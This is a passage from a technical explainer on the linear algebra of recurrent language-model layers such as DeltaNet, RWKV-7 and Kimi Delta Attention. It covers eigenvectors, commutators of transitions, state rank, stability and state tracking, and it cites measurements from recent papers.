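so $k_t$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $1 - \beta_t$. If $u$ is perpendicular to $k_t$, then $k_t^\top u = 0$ and $A_t u = u$, so $u$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. With keys of 128 dimensions, a common size, the matrix has one eigenvalue $1 - \beta_t$ and 127 eigenvalues equal to 1. Luo, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, used proof-checking software to confirm that all eigenvalues of DeltaNet's transitions are real, greater than 0 and at most 1.

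The matrix is also symmetric, so it has an eigenbasis of perpendicular vectors, one of which must lie along the key. The rest can be any perpendicular set in the remaining 127 dimensions, because all of those directions have the same eigenvalue. A single DeltaNet transition is therefore no harder to diagonalize than one of Mamba's. The difficulty starts with the second token, because its matrix needs a basis vector along a different key.

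### The commutator of two transitions

A fixed eigenbasis requires every two transitions to commute. For unit keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ with inner product $c = k_1^\top k_2$,

$$A_1 A_2 = I - \beta_1 k_1 k_1^\top - \beta_2 k_2 k_2^\top + \beta_1\beta_2\, c\, k_1 k_2^\top .$$

In the opposite order only the last term differs: it becomes $\beta_1\beta_2\, c\, k_2 k_1^\top$. Subtracting leaves

$$A_1 A_2 - A_2 A_1 = \beta_1\beta_2\, c\,\big(k_1 k_2^\top - k_2 k_1^\top\big).$$

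The spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, measures how much the order can matter. To find it, write $k_2 = c\,k_1 + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,n$, where $n$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $k_1$ in the plane of the two keys. Then

$$k_1 k_2^\top - k_2 k_1^\top = \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\big(k_1 n^\top - n k_1^\top\big).$$

The matrix in the last brackets turns vectors in that plane by 90 degrees and sends everything perpendicular to the plane to zero, so its norm is 1. The norm of the commutator is therefore

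$$\beta_1\beta_2\,|c|\,\sqrt{1-c^2} = \tfrac12\,\beta_1\beta_2\,|\sin 2\theta| ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the keys. It is zero when the keys are parallel, because both matrices then act along the same line, and when they are perpendicular, because each leaves the other's direction alone. It is largest at 45 degrees. With both write strengths equal to 1, the norm is 0.50 at 45 degrees, 0.43 at 60 and 0.17 at 80.

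Take $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.707, 0.707)$, with $\beta = 1$ for both:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With the writes left out and a starting state of $(1, 0)$, the result depends on the order of the two matrices. If $A_1$ comes first, it erases everything, leaving $(0, 0)$. If $A_2$ comes first, the state becomes $(0.5, -0.5)$, and $A_1$ then erases the first coordinate, leaving $(0, -0.5)$. The second coordinate, which started at zero, now holds half of what was in the first, with its sign reversed, even though no token wrote it there.

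The combined effect of several tokens is also harder to describe than in Mamba, where it depends only on the total time. The product $A_2 A_1$ in the example has rows $(0, -0.5)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. It is not symmetric, and its eigenvectors, $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$, are not perpendicular. A longer product generally has eigenvectors that none of the individual matrices have.

A DeltaNet layer has a fixed eigenbasis only if all keys with a nonzero write strength are pairwise parallel or perpendicular. A 128-dimensional space contains at most 128 mutually perpendicular lines, but the layer computes keys from tens of thousands of different tokens, usually mixed with the few tokens before them. This is why Rochau finds a fixed eigenbasis only for degenerate weights.

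### Subspaces that every transition preserves

Some structure can survive even when the individual directions do not. Consider a subspace $W$ of the state, and call it preserved if no transition moves content out of it. For a vector $w$ in $W$,

$$A_t w = w - \beta_t (k_t^\top w)\, k_t .$$

If $k_t$ is perpendicular to all of $W$, the second term vanishes and $w$ is unchanged. Otherwise some $w$ in $W$ has $k_t^\top w \neq 0$, and the result lies in $W$ only if $k_t$ does. So all transitions preserve $W$ exactly when each key (with nonzero $\beta$) either lies in $W$ or is perpendicular to it. The transitions then also preserve the perpendicular complement of $W$, so the state splits into two parts that never exchange content. Each write lies along its key, so it changes only one of the two parts.

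Suppose a state has four coordinates, and every key lies either in the plane of the first two or in the plane of the last two. Each transition then consists of two separate $2 \times 2$ blocks, one of which is the identity. The eigenvectors inside each plane still change from token to token, but one can follow the two planes separately. If the keys fall into more mutually perpendicular groups, the state splits into more blocks. When every block is one-dimensional, the blocks are the modes of a fixed eigenbasis.

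However, a single key with a component in both planes is enough to break an exact split between them. If the key is $(0.995, 0, 0.1, 0)$ and $\beta = 1$, the update adds about $-0.1$ to the third coordinate for each unit of content along the first. One such token has little effect, but a text may contain thousands of them.

The span of all the keys is always a preserved subspace. If the state starts empty, its content stays in this span, because writes only add content there and transitions never move content out. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) uses this fact to show that the rank of the state, the number of independent directions it contains, cannot exceed the rank of the keys or of the values. If a head's keys occupied only ten of its 128 dimensions, one could ignore the other 118. The transitions would still not commute within those ten unless every pair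 of keys was parallel or perpendicular.

### Gated DeltaNet and DeltaProduct

DeltaNet forgets slowly because each token erases along only one direction. Even with $\beta = 1$ throughout, emptying a state with $d$-dimensional keys takes $d$ tokens with independent keys. Gated DeltaNet solves this with a *gate* $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the token:

$$A_t = \alpha_t\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big).$$

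The eigenvalues are now $\alpha_t(1-\beta_t)$ along the key and $\alpha_t$ in every perpendicular direction. A token with $\alpha_t$ near 0 clears the whole state. The eigenvectors and preserved subspaces are the same as before. The commutator of two transitions gains the factor $\alpha_1\alpha_2$, so it is zero for the same pairs of keys.

Large models use Gated DeltaNet. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention. Removing the Gated DeltaNet layers multiplies perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplies it by about 82. Kimi Linear's layer, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), combines the delta rule with a separate decay rate for each coordinate of the key, instead of one gate for the whole state. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) also has a separate decay for each coordinate, and replaces the single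 write strength with separate gates for erasing and writing. With these changes, the key is in general no longer an eigenvector of its transition.

Over a stretch of text, the gates of Gated DeltaNet separate cleanly from the keys. The product of the transitions from token $i+1$ to token $j$ is

$$A_j \cdots A_{i+1} = \big(\alpha_j \cdots \alpha_{i+1}\big)\, R, \qquad R = \big(I - \beta_j k_j k_j^\top\big)\cdots\big(I - \beta_{i+1} k_{i+1} k_{i+1}^\top\big).$$

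The number in front scales everything in the state equally, like the decay in Mamba-2. $R$ depends on all the keys in between and on their order. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralShift*, used this split to study how long a trained Gated DeltaNet remembers. The product is not symmetric, so they looked at its singular values, which are the factors by which it shrinks a certain set of perpendicular input directions. They hid a sentence in a long text, asked about it 6,535 tokens later, and counted the directions that kept at least 37 per cent of their content over that distance. Only 18 heads had any such directions, 1,036 in total. On average, these directions held about 10 per cent of the squared length of the hidden sentence's key.

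Liu and colleagues then rescaled the weights that produce the gates, which raised the number of slow directions to 1,308 and the share of the key in them to 15 per cent. Average retrieval scores rose from 8.6 to 32.9. The slow directions here depend on every key between the hidden sentence and the question, whereas in Mamba one can read them off the learned matrix $A$ before seeing any text.

DeltaProduct moves in a different direction and takes several gradient steps per token. For each token it computes $n_h$ keys, values and write strengths, and its transition is a product of $n_h$ DeltaNet matrices. For two steps,

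$$A_t = \big(I - \beta_{t,2}\, k_{t,2} k_{t,2}^\top\big)\big(I - \beta_{t,1}\, k_{t,1} k_{t,1}^\top\big).$$

If the two keys are perpendicular, the product is symmetric and shrinks two directions instead of one. If they are identical, the product is a single DeltaNet matrix with write strength $\beta_{t,1} + \beta_{t,2} - \beta_{t,1}\beta_{t,2}$. Between these cases, the product is generally not symmetric, for the same reason as $A_2A_1$ in the example above, and one token can apply a transformation that DeltaNet needs two tokens to apply. When both write strengths are 2, each factor is a reflection. Together they rotate the state by twice the angle between the keys, in the plane the keys span, so the product may have no real eigenvectors in that plane.

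Siems and colleagues chose a product over the simpler matrix $I - \sum_j \beta_{t,j} k_{t,j} k_{t,j}^\top$ to keep the state stable. No factor can lengthen a vector, so the product cannot either. Computation grows in proportion to $n_h$, since the layer runs DeltaNet's recurrence on a sequence $n_h$ times as long. With three steps per token and no gate, DeltaProduct performed about as well on language as Gated DeltaNet. Siems and colleagues suggest this is because it can forget faster, since with 128-dimensional keys, three steps per token can empty the state in about 43 tokens.

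### What the keys of trained models look like

The commutator formula shows that transitions can fail to commute, but how far they do in practice depends on the angles between keys and on the write strengths. No published work seems to measure either directly in trained DeltaNet or Gated DeltaNet language models. The available evidence is about the rank of the state, the spread of the keys, and closely related layers.

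Nazari and Rusch measured the stable rank of the state in a DeltaNet with 370 million parameters and 128-dimensional keys. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It averaged about 7 out of a maximum of 128 (5.3 per cent) and ranged from about 1 to 20 across heads. The keys and queries were just as uneven. In a typical head, their strongest direction was about 500 times as strong as their weakest.

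Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, found a different pattern in Qwen3-Next, another model with Gated DeltaNet layers. About half of its heads had states of very low rank, while the rank of the others' states climbed towards the maximum of 128. Heads rarely switched groups over the course of a text, or between prose, code and mathematics. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Sun and colleagues measured rank by counting every singular value above one ten-thousandth of the largest. A state with one singular value of 1 and 127 of 0.01 has rank 128 by their measure and a stable rank of about 1.01.

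The weak directions still matter for some tasks. Nazari and Rusch removed half of the key coordinates from a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters and fine-tuned it briefly. Perplexity on Wikipedia text did not get worse (16.3, compared with 16.8 for the original), but accuracy at finding a hidden sentence in 4,000 tokens fell from 81 to 62 per cent. State rank is only indirect evidence about keys, since a state can also have low rank because its values are all alike.

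*One Token, Many Lessons* measured the participation ratio $P$ of the keys' covariance in models with 340 million parameters and 64-dimensional keys. $P$ is the square of the sum of the covariance's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. It would be 64 if the keys varied equally in all directions, but it was 16.1 for Gated DeltaNet-2 and 11.6 for KDA.

These numbers put a lower limit on how much keys overlap. Let $\mu$ be the average key, $m = \lVert\mu\rVert^2$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance. If the keys have length 1, as they do when they enter the recurrence, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ sum to $1 - m$. The average squared inner product of two keys drawn independently is then

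$$\mathbb{E}[c^2] = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2) + 2\mu^\top\Sigma\mu + m^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(1-m)^2}{P} + m^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{P+1}.$$

The root mean square of $c$ is therefore at least 0.24 for Gated DeltaNet-2 and 0.28 for KDA, compared with 0.125 for keys spread evenly over 64 dimensions. If two DeltaNet transitions have write strengths of 1 and keys with an inner product of 0.24, their commutator has norm 0.23, almost half the maximum. If DeltaNet's keys have a similar spread, its transitions are far from commuting.

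Part of this overlap probably comes from how the layers compute keys. In a typical DeltaNet layer, as Nazari and Rusch describe it, each key coordinate passes through a short convolution over the last few tokens and then through the activation function SiLU. SiLU never returns less than about $-0.28$ but has no upper limit, so keys lean towards positive coordinates. If the inputs to SiLU were independent standard normal numbers, two keys would have an average inner product of about 0.12 instead of 0.

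*One Token, Many Lessons* also measured how the next token's write to the state affects a stored association. In Gated DeltaNet-2, that write brought the stored value closer to its target in only 39 per cent of cases in the middle layer and 26 per cent in the last. The median effect in the middle layer was small, an increase in relative error of 0.013, but the state goes through thousands of writes.

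It is less clear whether keys fall into perpendicular groups. Nazari and Rusch prove that rotating all keys and queries of a head together leaves its output unchanged, so the recurrence itself favours no particular coordinates. But the convolution and SiLU act on individual coordinates, which makes the coordinate axes a privileged basis for the keys, although they are not eigenvectors of the transitions. In *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026) examined one layer of a 340-million-parameter DeltaNet and found that the eigenvectors of $\sum_t k_t k_t^\top$ lie fairly close to these axes.

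This would follow if keys used separate sets of coordinates, but it doesn't prove that they do. Suppose half the keys are $(0.8, 0.6)$ and half are $(0.8, -0.6)$. The sum of $kk^\top$ over all keys is diagonal, so its eigenvectors are the axes, but the two distinct keys have an inner product of 0.28 and their transitions do not commute.

Heads may also differ in how far their keys separate. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) studied a related model with 8 billion parameters, in which each token writes to 64 slots per head. For two tokens of ordinary text, an average of 24 per cent of the slots that either token used were used by both. This overlap was 3 per cent in some heads and 43 per cent in others. The heads with 3 per cent overlap come much closer to having independent blocks, though even that much overlap can link all the slots through chains of tokens.

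Siems and colleagues examined keys and write strengths together in a small experiment. They trained DeltaProduct to track rearrangements of four objects, a task where the order of operations matters. In one head, three dimensions accounted for over 95 per cent of the variation in the keys, and the write strengths were close to 2. That head's state therefore lies almost entirely in a three-dimensional subspace, and the transitions within it must not commute if the head is to track the rearrangements.

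The closest figures on write strength in language models come from *Kalman Delta Networks* (Bui, Huang and Ying, 2026). Its layers compute the write strength partly from how uncertain the stored value is, whereas DeltaNet computes it from the token alone. In trained models with 750 million parameters, a write removed on average between 0.81 and 0.94 of the error, depending on a setting that protects older content. If DeltaNet's write strengths are similar, they weaken the commutator only moderately. For example, with $\beta = 0.9$ for both tokens and an inner product of 0.24, the commutator's norm is 0.19.

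## RWKV-7: per-coordinate decay combined with a rank-one change

RWKV-7 combines the two mechanisms described so far. Each coordinate of the state has its own decay rate, as in Mamba, and each token also removes content along a direction of its own, as in DeltaNet. RWKV is a family of open-source recurrent language models. Its previous version, RWKV-6, had only the decay, so its transitions were diagonal and it had a fixed eigenbasis. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, added a generalized delta rule. They write vectors as rows. With columns, the recurrence is

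$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + \tilde k_t v_t^\top, \qquad A_t = \mathrm{diag}(w_t) - (a_t \odot \kappa_t)\,\kappa_t^\top ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each head has a state of 64 by 64 numbers.

### The parts of the transition

The vector $w_t$ holds one decay factor for each coordinate of the key. For each coordinate, the layer computes a number $d$ from the token and sets the factor to $\exp(-e^{-0.5}\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(d))$, which lies between 0.545 and 1. Decay can therefore remove at most 45.5 per cent of a coordinate's content per token. Peng and colleagues set this limit to keep training stable and to make fast GPU code numerically safe.

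The *removal key* $\kappa_t$ has length 1. The row vector $\kappa_t^\top S_{t-1}$ is the value that the old state returns for this key, and the layer subtracts $a_{t,i}\kappa_{t,i}$ times this vector from each row $i$ of the state. The vector $a_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, replaces DeltaNet's single write strength with a separate learning rate for each coordinate. The formula would reduce to DeltaNet's if every entry of $w_t$ were 1 and every entry of $a_t$ were $\beta_t$.

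The layer writes the new value at a different key, $\tilde k_t$, although both keys come from the same vector $k_t$. To get the removal key, the layer multiplies $k_t$ entry by entry by a learned vector $\xi$ and normalizes the result. To get the write key, it rescales each entry of $k_t$ by an amount that depends on $a_t$. In the released models, the entries of $\xi$ range from about $-5.3$ to 9.4, so the two keys can point in very different directions. For example, $k_t = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\xi = (4/3, -3/4)$ give the removal key $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $k_t$. In DeltaNet, by contrast, each token erases and writes at the same key.

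Peng and colleagues tested these choices in a small six-layer model. Its validation loss was 2.541. The loss rose to 2.609 with one decay factor for all coordinates, 2.591 with one learning rate for all coordinates, and 2.560 with the same key for removal and writing. Per-coordinate decay made the largest difference, and it also changes the eigenvectors the most.

### The eigenvectors of one transition

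In DeltaNet, the key and every vector perpendicular to it are eigenvectors. Neither is generally true in RWKV-7. Since $\kappa_t^\top\kappa_t = 1$,

$$A_t\kappa_t = (w_t - a_t)\odot\kappa_t ,$$

which is a multiple of $\kappa_t$ only if $w_t - a_t$ has the same value wherever $\kappa_t$ is nonzero. A vector $u$ perpendicular to $\kappa_t$ becomes $w_t \odot u$, which points in a new direction if the decays differ.

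The matrix still has an eigenbasis. Let $D_t = \mathrm{diag}(\sqrt{a_t})$, and change coordinates by dividing coordinate $i$ of the state by $\sqrt{a_{t,i}}$. In the new coordinates the transition is

$$D_t^{-1} A_t D_t = \mathrm{diag}(w_t) - c_t c_t^\top, \qquad c_t = \sqrt{a_t}\odot\kappa_t .$$

This matrix is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors. Multiplying those eigenvectors by $D_t$ gives an eigenbasis of $A_t$, whose vectors are usually no longer perpendicular.

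One can also write the eigenvectors down. If $A_t u = \lambda u$, then $(w_{t,i} - \lambda)\,u_i = a_{t,i}\kappa_{t,i}\,(\kappa_t^\top u)$ for every coordinate. When the decay factors are all different and $\kappa_t$ has no zero entries, this gives, up to a common factor,

$$u_i = \frac{a_{t,i}\,\kappa_{t,i}}{w_{t,i} - \lambda} .$$

In that case exactly one eigenvalue lies between each decay factor and the next larger one, and one more lies below the smallest. All 64 eigenvalues are different, so each eigenvector is unique up to scaling, and two RWKV-7 transitions typically have no eigenvector in common. This makes RWKV-7 further from having a fixed eigenbasis than DeltaNet, where any vector perpendicular to two tokens' keys is an eigenvector of both transitions. With 128-dimensional keys, two DeltaNet transitions share a 126-dimensional space of eigenvectors.

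Because $a_t$ changes with the token, the rescaling that makes one transition symmetric generally leaves the next one asymmetric. Even if $a_t$ were constant, so that one rescaling made every transition symmetric, the eigenvectors would still change with $w_t$ and $\kappa_t$.

### Perpendicular removal keys do not commute

Take two tokens with the same decays $w = (0.9, 0.6)$ and learning rates $a = (0.5, 0.5)$, but with removal keys $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. Their transitions are

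$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & -0.24 \\ -0.24 & 0.28 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.58 & 0.24 \\ 0.24 & 0.42 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$A_1$ has eigenvalues 0.83 and 0.17, the first along $(1, -0.44)$. $A_2$ has eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25, the first along $(1, 0.72)$. The removal keys are perpendicular, so two DeltaNet transitions with these keys would commute. Here

$$A_1A_2 - A_2A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.144 \\ -0.144 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

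The unequal decays cause the difference. Write $W_t = \mathrm{diag}(w_t)$ and $P_t = (a_t\odot\kappa_t)\kappa_t^\top$. The diagonal matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ commute with each other, which leaves

$$A_1A_2 - A_2A_1 = (P_1P_2 - P_2P_1) + (W_2P_1 - P_1W_2) - (W_1P_2 - P_2W_1).$$

The first bracket is the commutator of the two rank-one parts, which is zero in the example because the keys are perpendicular and the learning rates are equal. Each of the other two is the commutator of one token's decay and the other token's removal. The entry of $WP - PW$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $(w_i - w_j)\,a_i\kappa_i\kappa_j$, so it is nonzero whenever the removal key has components along two coordinates that decay at different rates. In the example, each of these two brackets contributes 0.072 to the upper right entry.

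DeltaNet's transitions also commute when the keys are parallel, but parallel removal keys do not guarantee this in RWKV-7. If both tokens have the removal key $(0.6, 0.8)$ but the second has decays $(0.6, 0.9)$ instead of $(0.9, 0.6)$, the commutator again has entries of size 0.144.

If every removal key lay along a coordinate axis, all transitions would be diagonal and would therefore commute, but this is a degenerate case of the kind that Rochau excludes. A weaker condition still splits the state into independent blocks. If the coordinates fall into two groups and each removal key has nonzero entries in only one group, no transition moves content between the groups. In DeltaNet, the blocks could be any two perpendicular subspaces, but in RWKV-7, unequal decays would generally mix subspaces that are tilted relative to the coordinate axes.

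### How products of stable transitions can grow

Peng and colleagues prove that, with the ranges above, every eigenvalue of $A_t$ lies strictly between $-1$ and 1 and at most one is negative. Their argument gives a tighter lower bound for the released models. In the rescaled coordinates, every eigenvalue of the decay matrix is above 0.545, and subtracting the rank-one part lowers the smallest one by less than 1, so no eigenvalue of $A_t$ falls below $-0.455$. They excluded the rest of the negative range from their language models because it made training unstable.

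Eigenvalues below 1 in size do not guarantee that the state stays bounded when the eigenvectors change from token to token. Peng and colleagues prove a bound on products of any number of transitions, but only for learning rates that stay the same at every token. In that case, a single rescaling of the coordinates makes all the transitions symmetric. A symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between $-1$ and 1 cannot lengthen a vector, so no product can either in the rescaled coordinates. In the original coordinates, a product can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of $1/\sqrt{a_{\min}}$, where $a_{\min}$ is the smallest learning rate. With $a_{\min} = 0.01$, for example, no product could lengthen a vector more than tenfold.

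In RWKV-7 the learning rates do depend on the token, and a small example shows that the bound can then fail. Let all decay factors be 0.99. The first token has $\kappa = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = (0.99, 0.01)$, and the second has $\kappa = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $a = (0.01, 0.99)$. Both transitions have eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.63, so the state decays if either token is repeated. But the product of the two transitions has an eigenvalue of 1.13, so if the tokens alternate, the state grows by 13 per cent with every pair, and by a factor of more than 200,000 after 100 pairs. The eigenvalues at each token, which are enough to predict how a mode evolves in Mamba, are therefore not enough to tell whether old content grows or shrinks in RWKV-7.

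Peng and colleagues reported no problems from varying learning rates in practice and kept them because they make the layer more expressive.

### Kimi Delta Attention and its complex variant

The closest relative of RWKV-7 in large deployed models is Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, built it by giving Gated DeltaNet a separate gate for each coordinate. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, which had 48 billion. KDA's transition is

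$$A_t = \big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big)\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t).$$

KDA decays the state and then applies the delta rule to what remains, whereas RWKV-7 computes its removal from the state before the decay. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet when all the gates in $\alpha_t$ are equal, and that a single number $\beta_t$ still controls the whole edit. That number sets both how much the layer erases and how much it writes, and both happen at the same key.

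KDA's transitions can also fail to commute when their keys are perpendicular. With gates $(0.9, 0.6)$, $\beta = 0.5$ and the two keys from the example above, the commutator has off-diagonal entries of 0.065 and $-0.097$. KDA's transitions cannot make the state grow, because neither the decay nor the delta-rule factor can lengthen a vector, and so no product of them can. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi et al., 2026) lists this as a difference from RWKV-7, whose transitions can lengthen vectors by default.

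All eigenvalues of a standard KDA transition are real, because for positive gates a rescaling by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ makes it symmetric. If the input stays the same, so does the transition, and a layer with real eigenvalues cannot sustain a smooth oscillation because each mode can only decay or keep flipping its sign. Luo and colleagues trained single layers on a synthetic signal whose dynamics have complex eigenvalues, and RWKV-7 predicted it less accurately than their own layer, which allows such eigenvalues. But when the tokens vary, products of RWKV-7 transitions can also have complex eigenvalues. For example, two tokens with all decays at 0.55, all learning rates at 0.99 and removal keys 45 degrees apart give a product with eigenvalues close to $\pm 0.24i$.

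Complex KDA produces a rotation within a single token by widening two ranges: the gates may lie anywhere between $-1$ and 1, and $\beta_t$ may reach 2. In two dimensions, gates of $(-1, 1)$ reflect the state by flipping its first coordinate. With $\beta = 2$ the delta-rule factor is also a reflection, in a direction set by the key, so the two together make a rotation, as two steps of DeltaProduct can. For the key $(0.707, 0.707)$,

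$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns the plane by 90 degrees. In a larger state, each transition has at most one pair of complex eigenvalues, and only if $\beta_t$ exceeds 1 and some gate is negative. Mamba-3 can rotate every pair of coordinates at every token, but the pairs are fixed. Complex KDA can rotate only one plane per token, and the plane depends on the token's key, so allowing complex numbers doesn't give it a fixed eigenbasis.

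Siems and colleagues gave a single layer a short cue from a synthetic drum-like waveform, followed by zeros, to test whether the rotations help it continue the waveform. Only the version with both ranges widened continued it accurately. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, the change made almost no difference. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.78, compared with 15.73 for KDA, and average accuracy on common-sense questions was 54.1 per cent for both. The language model still used the new ranges, and transitions with complex eigenvalues appeared during training, mostly in the first two layers. Siems and colleagues leave open what these transitions do.

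### The states of trained RWKV-7 models

Peng and colleagues also examined the states of trained 1.5-billion-parameter models as the models processed ten book excerpts of at least 8,192 tokens. The entries of RWKV-7's states stayed around 1 in magnitude and did not grow with the length of the text. In RWKV-5 and RWKV-6, which have no removal step, some entries reached the thousands.

After the first 32 tokens, RWKV-7's states also had a lower stable rank than those of the two older versions. Peng and colleagues found this surprising because RWKV-7 does better on tasks that need long memory. They suggest that the model stores information more compactly, but did not test this. As with DeltaNet, a low stable rank does not mean that the weaker directions are empty.

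In a separate test, Peng and colleagues trained a two-layer RWKV-7 with 64-dimensional keys to recall 256 key-value pairs, and it recalled 73 per cent of them, or about 187. A 64-dimensional space has at most 64 mutually perpendicular directions, so many of the keys it used must overlap.

The state can grow very large on texts much longer than those used in training. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SANE*, fine-tuned an RWKV-7 model with 400 million parameters on mathematical reasoning, using sequences of about 4,000 tokens, and then ran it on up to 100 million tokens. Within the training length, most entries of the state were below 0.1 and a few reached 10 to 20. After 528,000 tokens, larger values began to appear in certain heads. By 10 million tokens, some exceeded 100, although most of the state was still close to zero. Near 20 million tokens, the norm of the state passed $10^{19}$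 and the computation overflowed.

Lin and colleagues attribute the growth to a few directions in which repeated writes and amplification by the transitions outweigh the decay. Writes alone cannot explain the growth. The layer computes them from normalized inputs, which limits their size, and without amplification, 20 million writes would add up to $10^{19}$ only if their average size were about $5 \times 10^{11}$. The transitions must therefore have amplified old content. By Peng and colleagues' theorem, this amplification would have been bounded if the learning rates had been constant, so, rounding errors aside, the explosion depends on learning rates that vary from token to token, as in the two-token example above. Lin and colleagues did not examine which tokens or heads produce such combinations.

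Their remedy compresses large entries of the state after every 16 tokens by replacing each entry $s$ with $\tau\tanh(s/\tau)$. This leaves small entries almost unchanged and keeps all entries below a threshold $\tau$ that the model computes from the text. With moderate thresholds, the model averaged 33 to 36 per cent on eleven mathematics benchmarks after reading 100 million tokens, compared with 44 per cent for the unmodified model with no text before the questions. With looser thresholds, the state stayed finite but accuracy fell almost to zero.

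## What order-dependent transitions add, and whether a moving basis removes the difference

When all transition matrices of a layer commute, the product $A_t \cdots A_{s+1}$ that acts on an old write does not depend on the order of the tokens in between. Order still affects the state as a whole, because moving a token changes which transitions come after its own write. For example, a Mamba layer can store which of two commands came last if each command clears a mode and writes its own number there. But unlike DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7, it cannot apply two operations to the same old content and get a result that depends on their order.

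### Tracking a series of swaps

Researchers call tasks that depend on this kind of order *state tracking*. The model reads a series of updates and must report the resulting state, such as the position after several chess moves or the values of variables in a running program.

The standard example is a shell game. Three cups in a row hold the objects $a$, $b$ and $c$, which we write as the state $(a, b, c)$. One token swaps the contents of the first two cups and another swaps the contents of the last two:

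$$P_{12} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{23} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $P_{12}$ comes first, the state becomes $(b, a, c)$ and then $(b, c, a)$, whereas if $P_{23}$ comes first, it becomes $(a, c, b)$ and then $(c, a, b)$. The final position of every object therefore depends on the order of the two tokens.

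DeltaNet can produce both matrices if its write strength can reach 2. With the key $k = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt2$, the transition $I - 2kk^\top$ is $P_{12}$, and the key $(0, 1, -1)/\sqrt2$ gives $P_{23}$. Once the starting arrangement is in the state, the layer can track the game with one transition per swap and no further writes.

A single layer whose transitions commute cannot do this with one state for each of the six arrangements, even with the help of writes. Each swap would have to map the six states onto each other, so it would leave their average $m$ in place: $A_t m + b_t = m$. Subtracting this from the recurrence gives

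$$h_t - m = A_t\,(h_{t-1} - m).$$

Subtracting the average from the state cancels the writes and leaves only a product of transitions. This product is the same whatever order the transitions are applied in, but the result of a sequence of swaps depends on their order.

A commuting layer can get around this argument with an unlimited number of states. Let one swap send a number $x$ to $-x$ and the other send it to $1 - x$. Together they produce $x + 1$ in one order and $x - 1$ in the other. The remainder of $x$ after division by 3, together with whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, then identifies the arrangement. The transition is $-1$ for both tokens, so the transitions commute, and the result depends on order only through the writes. But $x$ can drift arbitrarily far from zero, and the rest of the network has to compute a remainder from it. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024),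 in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, describe the same drawback for a layer that solves parity by counting the 1s. The count eventually exceeds the available precision, and the remainder is a jagged function that is hard for networks to learn.

### Non-commuting transitions are not the same as reflections

The swap matrices do not commute, and each is also a reflection, with an eigenvalue of $-1$. These two properties are easy to confuse because widening DeltaNet's range of write strengths from $(0,1)$ to $(0,2)$ makes it good at state tracking, even though its transitions already fail to commute in the narrower range.

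Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, illustrate what the wider range adds. With $\beta = 1$ instead of 2, the key that swapped the first two cups gives

$$I - kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which replaces both values with their average. Such averages do not commute. Starting from $(1, 0, 0)$, averaging the first pair and then the second gives $(0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$, while the opposite order gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. But averaging destroys the difference between the two values, and no later average can bring it back. A smaller $\beta$ only slows the loss. At $\beta = 0.5$, each application halves the difference, whereas a true swap reverses its sign and keeps its size.

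Whether a layer can solve parity depends on the sign of its transitions' eigenvalues, not on whether the transitions commute. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn showed that diagonal layers with only positive entries cannot solve parity for inputs of every length. Grazzi and colleagues extended the result to non-diagonal layers, showing that a network with finitely many layers and finite precision can solve parity at every length only if some transition in some layer has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. The proof uses a long run of 1s as input, so the same matrix acts at every step. If its eigenvalues are all real and at least zero, the state either diverges or converges, and in finite precision the network eventually cannot distinguish an odd run from an even one. DeltaNet with $\beta$ below 1 therefore fails at parity even though its transitions do not commute, while a diagonal layer with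 the single entry $-1$ can solve it with transitions that commute.

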